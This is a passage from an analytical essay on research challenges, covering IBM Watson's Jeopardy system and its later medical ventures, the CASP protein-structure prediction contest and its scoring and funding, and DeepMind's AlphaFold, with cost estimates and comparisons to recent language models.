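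Watson looked for evidence on each remaining candidate by searching again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue. For "Nixon" it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs assessed such evidence. One counted the words that the sentence shared with the clue, and another looked for long matching stretches of text. Both scored "Ford" nearly as high as "Nixon", since the sentence contains both names. A third program compared the grammar, found that Nixon received the pardon, and scored him higher. Other programs checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and it dropped Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

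Watson then merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer was right. The team had trained this part of the system on old clues with known answers. It had learned, for instance, that a score useful for factual clues might be of little use for puzzles.

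Finally, Watson had to decide whether to buzz. Suppose a clue is worth *v* dollars and the confidence is *c*. Answering wins *v* with probability *c* and loses *v* with probability 1 − *c*, so the average gain is

*c* × *v* − (1 − *c*) × *v* = (2*c* − 1) × *v*

This is positive whenever the confidence is above 50%. The real rule was more complicated because the aim was to finish ahead of two opponents, not to win the most money on average. Gianchandani reports that Watson used a higher confidence threshold when it was leading and took more risks when it was behind.

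All this took two hours per clue on a single processor. The searches and scores hardly depended on one another, so the engineers could run them at the same time on many processors. The final version had 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, and took about three seconds per clue.

### Measuring progress

A system that may decline to answer needs two measures. For any minimum level of confidence, the team calculated

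share attempted = clues answered ÷ all clues

precision = clues answered correctly ÷ clues answered

and plotted precision against share attempted. Lowering the minimum makes the system answer more clues, usually with lower precision.

The curve shows how well a system can tell which of its answers are right, as well as how many it gets right. Suppose two systems would each get 40 out of 100 clues right if they had to answer everything. One can perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so when it attempts only its best 50 clues, it still gets 40 right and its precision is 80%. The other can't separate them at all, so its precision stays at about 40% however few clues it attempts. The first would be a fair Jeopardy player, while the second would lose money because most of its answers would be wrong.

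The team plotted human winners on the same chart, using nearly 2,000 past games. The winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. The engineers called this region the "winners cloud". Jennings was well beyond most of it, answering 62% of clues with 92% precision. When Watson attempted 70% of clues, its precision was about 70% at the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010. The comparison favors Watson somewhat, because a human winner's share includes only clues on which that player beat two rivals to the buzzer, and Watson didn't have to compete for the clues it attempted.

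In effect the team ran a common task inside the company. They tested the whole system every two weeks on clues it had not seen, and added a new technique only if it improved the overall result. They carried out more than 5,500 experiments in three years. One scientist sorted the test clues by date and found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show had made its clues quirkier.

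In 2008 the engineers also tried DeepQA on TREC questions to see whether it could do more than play Jeopardy. It got about 35% right at first and more than 60% after a few weeks of adaptation, while the two older systems, which were designed for TREC, had scored less than 50%. The method carried over to another kind of quiz, though one that also had short factual answers that somebody had already written down.

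### The match and the buzzer

IBM approached Harry Friedman, the show's executive producer, around 2008, once Watson had reached the edge of the winners cloud. Friedman told Thompson that he took the idea seriously because of IBM's record with Deep Blue. Baker writes in *The programmer's dilemma* that Friedman still wanted to see a working machine by 2009. The two sides agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed a spoken explanation from the host.

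The match was recorded at IBM's laboratory in January 2011, in front of the company's executives and clients, and aired over three evenings in February. Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, Jeopardy's biggest money winner. Watson won $77,147 over two games, compared with $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. IBM gave the $1 million first prize to charity.

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The final clue, in the category U.S. Cities, described a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and its second largest after a battle. Watson answered "Toronto" with 14% confidence, ahead of the correct answer, Chicago, at 11%. In normal play it would not have buzzed in with confidence that low, but every contestant must answer the final clue. Watson had learned from old games that the category was often a poor guide to the answer,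 so it did not rule out cities outside the United States. It lost only the $947 it had bet.

The buzzer caused more argument. Contestants may not press it until the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a fraction of a second. Watson received the clue as text when the others saw it, and could press within 10 milliseconds of the signal if its confidence in an answer was high enough. Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that Watson was first on 24 of 30 clues in one round. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) thought the show would have been closer and more interesting without buzzers, or with a tenth of a second's delay on Watson's. He wrote that nobody needed another demonstration that computers react faster than people.

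Ferrucci countered that people can hear the host and time their press to the end of the clue, which Watson could not do. Skilled players sometimes press with almost no delay, and both opponents said Watson's speed was not necessarily unfair. In the practice games Thompson watched a year earlier, people often beat Watson to the buzzer because it was still computing its answer.

The buzzer still probably explains much of the margin. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, cite an analysis by Daniel O'Leary in which Watson was right on 94.1% of the clues it was confident enough to attempt. That is very close to Jennings's usual 92%, so Watson won so heavily because it got to answer far more often. Ferrucci and colleagues had also pointed out before the match that two games are too few to show who is better.

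### What the challenge added

IBM did not say what Watson cost. According to International Business Times' *IBM prepares for machine vs man Jeopardy! showdown*, the company was spending around $6 billion a year on research and development but did not reveal how much went to grand challenges. Counts of the team range from about 20 to 28 people. At the $150,000 per person-year assumed for Deep Blue, 20 people working for four years would have cost $12 million, not including computers, practice games and publicity.

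IBM already had four people working on question answering, which gives us a rough idea of what it would have done without the challenge. Keeping just those four on the work would have cost about $2.4 million over the same period. So the challenge added perhaps $10 million in salaries, or four-fifths of the total, although some of the new recruits would otherwise have done other research at IBM.

The Jeopardy challenge added little effort outside IBM. Henry Lieberman of MIT, writing in MIT Technology Review's *A Worthwhile Contest for Artificial Intelligence* (2011), disliked scientific contests because they encourage secrecy and waste the losers' time and money. He approved of this one partly because IBM was the only research team in it. But a contest with one entrant cannot draw in competitors, which is a large part of what a public funder would hope to achieve. IBM did work with several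 universities, and it helped start a project for sharing question-answering software.

### From the quiz show to the hospital

The day after the broadcast, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that customers wanted to buy Watson, but IBM had little to sell. Ferrucci warned his colleagues that Watson was built to find word patterns and predict quiz answers, and might well fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. They listened politely, but "it wasn't the marketing message," Ferrucci, who left IBM in 2012, later said.

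The company chose medicine as its main target. John Kelly, the head of IBM's research laboratories, had told Thompson before the match that he wanted to create "a Watson M.D.", and in February 2011 executives talked of having a doctor's assistant ready in as little as 18 months. IBM set up a Watson business unit in 2014, promising to invest more than $1 billion, and added a separate health unit in 2015. It spent over $4 billion buying companies that held medical data, bills and scans.

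The most expensive public failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Watson was meant to read patients' records and the cancer literature, then recommend treatments at the bedside. It had trouble with doctors' notes and patient histories. Partway through, the hospital changed its records system, and Watson could not access the new one. MD Anderson gave up on the project in 2016, after four years and $62 million, about five times the estimated salary bill for building Watson.

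A project at the University of North Carolina got further. Norman Sharpless, who ran the cancer centre there, told Lohr that the doctors and the engineers "talked past each other for about a year". The doctors had seen Jeopardy and expected a machine with answers, while the engineers were frustrated by gaps in the genetic data. Eventually they found that Watson was suited to reading thousands of papers for mentions of mutations and matching them to a patient's genes. It sometimes turned up treatments the doctors might have missed. But it was not useful or flexible enough to sell, and IBM dropped the product at the end of 2020.

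In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the health unit's data and analysis business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion, far below what IBM had paid for acquisitions alone.

IBM kept the Watson name for a range of business software. It claimed 40,000 Watson customers in 2021, though it did not publish Watson's financial results. In tests that year by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Watson's language tools did as well as those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and sometimes better. IBM's history of the project also lists weather forecasts and the analysis of satellite images among Watson's later achievements. It is hard to see how a machine built to answer trivia questions contributed to these, so the brand's success is poor evidence that the challenge was valuable.

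### Why winning did not make a product

IBM says wrong turns are normal when a company tries to sell pioneering technology. Rob Thomas, who ran the Watson business, described a technical achievement, then years of experiments with large service contracts, then a move to ordinary products. Manoj Saxena, an earlier head of the business, said the problems were much harder, and took much longer, than anyone had expected. The difficulty may explain why the work took so long, but not why IBM began with cancer. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended narrower trials, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, and said he was told he didn't understand.

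Ferrucci's explanation, that Watson was built for a quiz, is more convincing. But he had also raised expectations. His team's 2010 paper presents DeepQA as a general design and lists health care among its uses, and after the match he was working on a medical version. He imagined a system that would show doctors its evidence and ask them for missing information, which is very different from a machine that reads a chart and announces a treatment.

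Jeopardy had several features that made Watson possible and that cancer care lacks. Every clue has one agreed answer, and usually someone has written it down. The team needed thousands of old clues with known answers to train Watson to judge its own confidence, and Jeopardy had them. Watson could also stay silent when unsure, and a mistake cost only a few hundred dollars. In cancer care, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and much of the relevant information is in hurried notes about one patient. Ferrucci's slides show that one of the first medical trials used 188 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for physicians, so the trial kept most of the features that had made Jeopardy suitable for Watson.

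A challenge closer to medical practice would have exposed these problems earlier and more cheaply. Kohn's drug reactions might have made a good one, since the outcome is clear and doctors could use the prediction. But millions of people would not have watched it, and a large audience was one of IBM's aims.

### The same clues in 2026

Fifteen years after the match, general-purpose AI models can do most of what Watson did without any special engineering. Noever and McKee tested a small, freely available model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 529,939 clues from 41 years of the show. The model is a 9-gigabyte file that runs on a single graphics card. Using only what it had learned in training, with no documents to search, it got 67% right. O'Leary puts Watson's accuracy on all the clues in the 2011 match at 75.4%.

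The small model did best on science (88%) and places (87%). It did almost as well on high-value clues as on low-value ones, which suggests that convoluted phrasing, a large part of Watson's difficulty, no longer matters much. Its worst category was wordplay, such as anagrams and rhymes, at 58%. It scored 48% on the final clue of each game, which tends to need an indirect step in reasoning.

Some of the model's success could come from memorized clues, because old ones are all over the internet. Noever and McKee tested this by looking separately at 8,950 clues broadcast after its training data ended, and it still got 65%. IBM routinely tested Watson on clues it had not seen, and Watson beat Jennings and Rutter on new ones, so Noever and McKee are wrong to say that it would have scored zero on clues written after it was built.

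A much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 96% of a sample of 300 clues and 95% of another 300 from the later period. It is newer than Qwen2.5, so its training data may have included some of those later clues. Noever and McKee don't break down Opus's results by type of clue, so wordplay could still be a weakness. By IBM's count, puzzles make up only 2% to 3% of clues, or six to nine in a sample of 300, so Opus could have missed all of them and still scored 95%.

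Recalling facts and interpreting awkward clues are now routine. But Noever and McKee made the models answer every clue, so the scores don't measure how well a model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. IBM's engineers put much of their effort into that ability, and a doctor using such a system would depend on it.

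## CASP: the blind test of protein prediction, its rules and its budget

Academics had been running CASP for 24 years when DeepMind first entered in 2018. The company therefore had an existing contest to enter, whereas IBM had to persuade a television producer to stage its quiz match.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The prediction problem is to work out that shape from the order of the amino acids alone. The American biochemist Christian Anfinsen gave researchers reason to think this was possible. He unfolded a protein called ribonuclease, let it refold and found that it always returned to its original shape, so the sequence had to determine the shape. He shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in chemistry for this work.

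Cyrus Levinthal of MIT pointed out that nobody could find a protein's shape by trying every possible one. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take more than 10²⁸ years, yet real proteins fold within seconds.

Laboratories can measure a structure instead, traditionally by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. Measuring a single structure can take years, according to Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, so a reliable way to calculate structures would save much work.

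Many groups had been trying to calculate protein structures since about 1970. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, told Durrani for a Chemistry World article that when he joined the field he was shocked by how hard it was to know whether a method worked. Researchers were testing their own programs on proteins whose structures were already public, so they easily fell into the self-assessment trap. In 1994 Moult and his colleague Krzysztof Fidelis started CASP as a blind test to prevent this.

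### How a round works

CASP depends on laboratories sharing results they haven't yet published. For CASP17, the 2026 round, the organisers accepted offers of structures until 10 July and asked for the measurements by 1 September. Until the predictions are in, the laboratory can't describe the structure in a paper, a preprint or a conference talk. In return, its researchers may co-author an article in a special issue of a journal. This is a modest reward for delaying publication, but laboratories provided 1,300 targets for prediction over the first sixteen rounds, about 80 a round, according to CASP's call for new targets.

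From late April to the end of July, the organisers release the amino-acid sequences, and anyone may register and send in predicted structures. Some entrants are expert groups, who can use their own judgement on each protein. Others are automated programs, called servers, which typically have to answer within about three days.

Independent assessors from universities and public laboratories then compare the predictions with the measured structures. They may not compete in the part of the test they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. The assessors can add new measures, but where possible they also apply those of the previous round so that people can see how far the field has advanced. The organisers put every prediction and score on the website, so a losing team can check the ranking.

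CASP offers no cash prize. It invites the best entrants, and those with the most interesting methods, to speak at the closing conference, provided they have submitted a written description of what they did. CASP (2026) gives this rule in its timetable as "no abstract - no recognition". The rule lets everyone learn from the winners before the next round and gives some protection against the secrecy that developed in computer chess. But an abstract provides much less detail than working code, so a winner can comply and still be hard to copy.

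### The score

CASP's main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many residues (the amino acids in the chain) are close to their true positions. It does this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and looks each time for the alignment that fits the most residues. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two carbon atoms joined in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart. If *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages of residues within each distance,

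GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

If 60% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82. A score in the 20s or 30s means the prediction looks nothing like the real protein.

Using four distances gives partial credit for a roughly correct shape. It also stops one bad stretch from ruining the score of a good prediction, as can happen with the more obvious measure, the root-mean-square distance, which is the square root of the average squared error across residues. Suppose a team predicting a protein of 100 residues places 95 perfectly but gets a loose tail of five wrong by 30 ångströms each. Its root-mean-square distance is 6.7 ångströms. A team that misplaced every residue by 6.7 ångströms would get the same score, although its prediction would be useless for most purposes. GDT_TS gives the first team 95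 and the second 25.

The score covers only a protein's main chain and leaves out the side groups that stick out from it, which often matter when a drug binds to the protein. Because the measured structure contains errors, even a perfect method would not score 100 every time.

### What people learned before 2018

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), who include both of CASP's founders, recall in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that assessors in the early rounds mainly asked whether the methods were any use at all. Durrani writes that the winning score stayed around 30 to 40 for many years, while Chen gives a range from the 30s to the 50s. Scores this low are typical of hard targets, which are proteins with no close relative in the Protein Data Bank. When a protein does have a close relative there, a team can use the relative's shape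 as a template and score much higher.

The scores hardly rose, but entrants were learning which ideas to drop. Moult told Chen that the field would have pursued some "enthusiasms" for years if CASP had not shown that they didn't work. Nobody has counted the years saved, and Moult is not neutral, since he founded CASP, but a researcher whose method had just come last in public would have found it hard to argue that it was promising.

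In 1998 David Baker's group at the University of Washington entered Rosetta, a program that modelled stretches of fewer than ten amino acids and combined them into a whole protein. Rosetta remained among the best programs for years. Other groups tried to predict which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. When one of a touching pair changes during evolution, the other often changes to match, so related proteins from many species contain clues about the shape. This work led to the neural networks that entrants were using by 2018.

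The organisers also ran separate contests on problems that were holding everyone up. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction* (2020), a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health, lists three: predicting contacts, refining a rough model, and estimating how accurate a model is. Entrants became good at estimating accuracy well before they became good at predicting structures. These estimates are useful because a biologist can work with an imperfect structure if it is clear which parts to trust.

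CASP posed the same problem, with much the same test, for more than two decades without producing a solution, so these can't have been enough. Neural networks also had to improve, which happened mostly in other fields, and laboratories had to keep measuring structures for the networks to learn from. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) therefore goes too far in calling the clear statement of the problem and the consistent evaluation the "critical contribution" behind AlphaFold. CASP made sure that everyone would recognise a better method as soon as it arrived.

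Even CASP's organisers did not foresee how soon predictions would rival experiments. In a grant application written in 2020, they expected neural networks to bring further major advances, but described predictions as "seldom competitive with experiment". Later that year, AlphaFold's predictions matched experiments in many cases.

### What it costs

NIH paid $638,990 in the 2024 financial year to run CASP, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The money went to a centre at the University of California, Davis, whose two full-time staff register entrants, find targets, collect and check the predictions, calculate the scores and write the software for all this. The award had hardly changed since 2020, so inflation had cut its value by about a sixth. Meanwhile, the workload grew from 57,000 predictions in 2018 to more than 128,000 in 2024.

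A round takes two years, so each one cost NIH about $1.3 million, roughly a tenth of the estimated salary bill for building Watson. The grant ran from 2012 to 2025. If NIH paid about the same every year, the total was a little over $8 million.

This is the running cost, and it is low partly because so many people work without pay from CASP. CASP17 has five teams of assessors. If each team puts in one person-year, at the $150,000 assumed earlier for IBM's engineers, their time is worth $750,000, more than the centre's budget for a year. At the same rate, half a person-year from each of the 110 groups that entered in 2024 would be worth over $8 million for that round alone. Most entrants were academics, so public grants probably paid for much of their time, though many would have worked on protein structure anyway. CASP's budget also excludes the cost of measuring the targets, which the laboratories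 paid.

### When the grant ran out

The NIH grant lapsed in 2025. Google DeepMind then made a one-time gift, enough to keep CASP going for about a year. If the gift started when the grant ended, it ran out around the middle of the CASP17 season. CASP's website still names an NIH institute as its sponsor, but that alone doesn't show that NIH has renewed the grant.

CASP has a conflict of interest because it takes money from a past winner. The conflict is less serious than at IBM's chess match, where IBM paid the officials, because CASP's funder can't see the hidden structures, the main scores come from a formula, and outsiders can recalculate them.

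A funder could still influence what CASP tests. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, as do Baker and other scientists whose groups have competed. So far, though, there is no sign that the gift has led to favourable treatment for DeepMind. The organisers have moved away from testing mainly single proteins, on which AlphaFold does very well. Their call for CASP17 targets said of proteins tried on AlphaFold3, the company's 2024 version, "If it struggles, we want it," and gave the rule of thumb that a protein it can model well is probably too easy.

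The greater danger is that CASP will depend on a company, which can lose interest in a field once it has won. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) reports that DeepMind has already disbanded the group that built AlphaFold. CASP is valuable because it has repeated the same kind of test for over thirty years, and a one-year gift is a poor way to fund that. An endowment of about $16 million, paying out 4% a year, would cover the old grant indefinitely and leave CASP owing nothing to any competitor.

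### The plateau in 2024

For single proteins, the best predictions in CASP16 were hardly better than two years earlier. The typical best score has been above 90 since 2020, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think there is little room left to improve because predictions for most proteins already match the measurements about as well as experimental error allows. In three cases, an assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structure. Large proteins were the main exception. Of the 21 protein units whose best prediction scored below 90, 18 came from targets with at least 500 amino acids.

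Predictions of complexes, in which several chains fit together, still had room to improve. The assessors scored them on how well entrants predicted the contacts between chains. If *p* is the share of predicted contacts that are real and *r* is the share of real contacts that the entrant predicted, the score is 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The best scores averaged around 0.8. Complexes of an antibody and its target were the hardest, probably because the two have not evolved together and so lack the usual evolutionary clues. Even the best predictions were poor for three of eight such complexes.

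Predictions were poor for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that, like protein, folds into complicated shapes. Neural networks did no better than older methods, and almost every prediction made without a similar known structure to copy was bad. This is probably because the Protein Data Bank has far fewer RNA structures to learn from. A well-run test can't make up for missing data, so CASP's success may be hard to repeat in fields that lack it.

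Most of the successful entrants had built on AlphaFold, by feeding it better collections of related sequences or by running it many times and choosing among the results. Choosing was difficult. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the two groups that produced the best models had a much smaller lead when only each group's first-ranked model counted. The organisers also gave everyone about 8,000 ready-made models for many of the targets, so that groups with little computing power could compete. This helped some weaker groups but generally did not improve on the best predictions, so the leaders needed more than extra computing power to do better.

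The drug makers Roche and Idorsia supplied targets for CASP16, drawn from their data on 228 complexes of proteins with small drug-like molecules. These were the first such data CASP had received from pharmaceutical firms. Neural networks clearly beat older methods at predicting these complexes, but often fell short of experimental accuracy.

### CASP17

The organisers designed the 2026 round around such weak spots. It covered immune complexes, RNA and DNA, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, proteins that switch between several shapes, and a group of difficult proteins. Entrants at first had to predict the structures of complexes without knowing how many copies of each chain they contained, because biologists often don't know this either.

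The list of difficult proteins includes those in cell membranes and those from viruses, although the organisers' analysis had found membrane proteins no harder than others and viral ones only slightly harder. That analysis included only 15 membrane protein units from three rounds, so it was reasonable to look again. But choosing targets because AlphaFold3 fails on them makes the rounds hard to compare, since average scores could fall in 2026 even if every method had improved.

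Interest in CASP has continued since its organisers declared the original problem largely solved. According to CASP (2026), 269 groups had registered by early June, of which 195 were expert groups and 74 were servers.

The results came out at the end of November, as entrants gathered in Rome. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, China, came first for single proteins, immune complexes and complexes overall, according to a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the highest-scoring result. It ran on Tianhe, a state-owned supercomputer, so industrial-scale computing no longer has to come from a company. Mao and Yang got their information from the supercomputing centre and list only its team's successes, which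 do not include drug-like molecules.

No large technology firm appears to have entered a server. CASP's *Servers Queries* lists more than 70, most of them named after academic laboratories, and none recognisably belongs to Google, Microsoft or another company of that size. It does not list the expert groups, so a firm could have entered that way. But one server's name suggests that a university laboratory ran Protenix, an open model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Other servers appear to come from winners of an RNA contest on Kaggle, a competition website that Google owns.

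In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published protein-prediction results outside CASP, from general-purpose models not built for the task. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang mentions an outside benchmark on which such models beat the best automatic methods of the early CASPs. But those structures have been public for decades, so the models may be remembering them. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Tong Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

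It can be hard for an AI company to prove that its model isn't relying on memory. Moult had the same difficulty in 1994, when researchers were testing their programs on proteins whose structures they could look up. The company could enter the next CASP, which is open to anyone and due in 2028 if it gets funding.

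## AlphaFold: why DeepMind entered CASP, what it achieved and why it left

DeepMind, the London AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010, wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. It began with games because they were a convenient place to try out ideas. In 2016 its Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Rodney Brooks had warned twenty years earlier that tree search would not be enough for Go. AlphaGo still searched, but it used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth looking at.

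DeepMind, by then part of Google, started on proteins that same year. Press reports often give 2018 as the start, but DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), its announcement of its second CASP result, mentions four years of work. The earlier date is also more plausible because DeepMind came first at CASP in 2018 and could hardly have built a winning system in a few months.

### Why protein folding

In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed three features of a problem that suits AI. It should have far too many possible answers to try one by one. It should have a clear objective, a number that the program can try to raise or lower. And it should have plenty of data, or an accurate and fast simulator that can produce more.

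Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, a clear winner, and rules that let a program play itself any number of times. Proteins are a fairly close match. Hassabis put the number of shapes a typical protein could take at about 10³⁰⁰, and laboratories had already measured some 170,000 structures. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, he repeated the three criteria and added that DeepMind looks for "root node problems", whose solution opens up whole new branches of research.

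Hassabis seems to have meant the second mark to refer to the objective a program needs in order to search or learn, although it sounds like a description of CASP. He told Manyika that in a natural system the objective might be to minimise free energy, a physical quantity that is lowest when a protein has settled into shape. AlphaFold learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, and could have done so without CASP. CASP provided a trustworthy way to judge the results. The lecture calls it the "gold standard benchmark" and thanks its community, but does not say that CASP decided the choice of problem.

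John Moult, CASP's co-founder, came closer to saying so in August 2026. He told Scientific American (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*) that DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could test itself cleanly, and so "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves" whether it had succeeded. His account is plausible, since a newcomer to biology could easily have fallen into the self-assessment trap. But Moult was describing other people's reasons ten years later, and he has an obvious interest in presenting CASP as important.

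Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed against DeepMind in 2018, had reached a similar view by the end of 2020. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he observed that DeepMind cared about making a splash and liked problems with clear goals and measures, a point he credited to Hassabis. Most of science doesn't offer such problems, but protein prediction had "literally a leaderboard every two years".

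Some evidence, however, suggests that DeepMind didn't need a public contest to take on a scientific problem. Hassabis's lecture also lists the company's work on nuclear fusion and new materials, fields with no equivalent of CASP. He told Manyika that he had dreamed of simulating a living cell for over twenty years, which is longer than DeepMind has existed, so he would probably have taken the company into biology sooner or later.

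None of these statements shows that CASP caused the decision. At most, CASP probably helped determine which biological problem DeepMind tried first, and it gave the team a deadline every two years. If so, CASP added a lot to protein prediction but less to science as a whole, because the same people would otherwise have worked on another scientific problem.

### The first AlphaFold, 2018

At CASP13, in 2018, AlphaFold came first in free modelling, the category for proteins with no similar known structure to copy. AlQuraishi (2018) reports in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that scores had been almost flat for about ten years before academic groups raised them in 2014 and 2016. In 2018 the runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by about as much as the recent trend predicted, and AlphaFold by nearly twice as much.

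AlphaFold's lead was smaller when AlQuraishi counted all the targets, including proteins with a known relative. Zhang's group was not far behind, and AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. He also noted that academics had made an equally large advance between 2014 and 2016, which drew few if any headlines. DeepMind's publicity department generated some of the excitement.

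DeepMind's method built on academic work. Several groups, including that of Debora Marks, now at Harvard Medical School, had used evolutionary clues to predict which pairs of residues were in contact. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group greatly improved these predictions with a deep neural network. Xu and DeepMind then each began, apparently independently, to predict the distance between each pair of residues rather than only whether they were in contact.

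Xu used only the most likely distance for each pair. DeepMind kept the network's whole range of probabilities and turned it into a cost for any proposed structure:

cost = − Σ log [ *p*ᵢⱼ(*d*ᵢⱼ) / *r*ᵢⱼ(*d*ᵢⱼ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of residues *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them in the proposed structure. The network assigns that distance a probability *p*, and *r* is a background probability learned without reference to the particular protein. If *p* is twice *r*, that pair lowers the sum by log 2. The program added a term for ordinary physics, then adjusted the chain a little at a time until the total stopped falling.

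DeepMind started with more complicated ways of assembling a structure and discovered only halfway through CASP13 that this simple one worked as well. AlQuraishi guessed that half of AlphaFold's improvement came from a few good ideas like this, and half from the engineering of the network. He also thought that academics had already known enough to compete. Xu was predicting distances but had a basic program for folding the chain, while Zhang had a sophisticated folding program but still predicted only contacts. Combining the two methods might have rivalled AlphaFold, but the groups were competing and did not share their work.

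### CASP14, 2020

DeepMind rebuilt the system for the next round. AlphaFold 2's median score on GDT_TS, CASP's 100-point accuracy measure, was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the free-modelling ones. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. According to AlQuraishi, AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. On some of them it scored almost 90, while the next best group scored around 20, no better than a random guess.

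Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of those were for structures that laboratories had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on floppy proteins that have no single shape to predict. The other three proteins belonged to complexes, and AlphaFold 2 handled only one chain at a time. The organisers analysed the targets and rated them harder than those of the previous few rounds, although AlQuraishi had wondered whether it was an easy year.

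In 2018 he had privately expected most targets to score above 90 only in the late 2020s. By that guess DeepMind was seven to nine years early, about the same lead that Deep Blue had over ordinary chess computers. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and then president of the Royal Society, said the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

Whether AlphaFold 2 had "solved" the problem depends on the standard. Hassabis said in his lecture that predictions needed an average error below 1 ångström to be useful to experimentalists, but DeepMind reported a typical error of about 1.6 in its 2020 announcement. By AlQuraishi's figures, a quarter of the predictions had an error below 1 ångström. The gap may matter less than it seems, because one loose tail on a protein can inflate this kind of average, and AlQuraishi thought that 3 or 4 ångströms was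 good enough for many questions in biology. Andrei Lupas, one of that year's CASP assessors, provided better evidence of usefulness when he used AlphaFold's models to solve a structure that his laboratory had been stuck on for nearly a decade.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species. It lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. A second table stores its current estimate of how each pair of residues is related in space.

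Earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold, boiled the aligned sequences down to statistics about pairs before the network saw them. AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences themselves with a technique called attention. To update one entry in a table, the network gives each of the other relevant entries a weight and takes the weighted average of what they contain:

update = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

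Here each *v* is the information in one entry, and the weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. The network learns how to set the weights, so it can, for example, give almost no weight to a sequence that ended up in the table by mistake. Information passes back and forth between the two tables many times, so the network's idea of the shape and its reading of the sequences improve each other.

The last part of the network directly outputs the residues' coordinates in space. The system then feeds this structure back in and repeats the process to refine it. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

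DeepMind trained all of this as a single system, so it could use errors in the final coordinates to correct every earlier stage. Predicting coordinates directly also prevents contradictory distances. A program that predicts each distance separately might put points A and B 4 ångströms apart, B and C also 4, and A and C 10, though A and C could then be at most 8 apart. The first AlphaFold needed its scoring formula to find the best compromise between such predictions.

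Academics had several of these ideas first. AlQuraishi and, separately, John Ingraham and colleagues had built the first systems that predicted structure from sequence in one trainable program. Neither system could compete with the leading methods, because both used much less of the evolutionary information. AlphaFold 2 also took in the known structures of related proteins, which is one of the field's oldest techniques. David Baker's group, which came second in 2020, did something similar.

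### People and computers

About ten people worked on the first AlphaFold. DeepMind's CASP14 abstract has 30 authors, including 18 joint first authors. If ten people worked for the first two years and all 30 for the next two, the total is 80 person-years. At the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for IBM's engineers, that comes to $12 million, the same as the estimate for Watson. DeepMind probably paid its researchers more than $150,000, but some of the 30 were managers or worked mainly on other projects.

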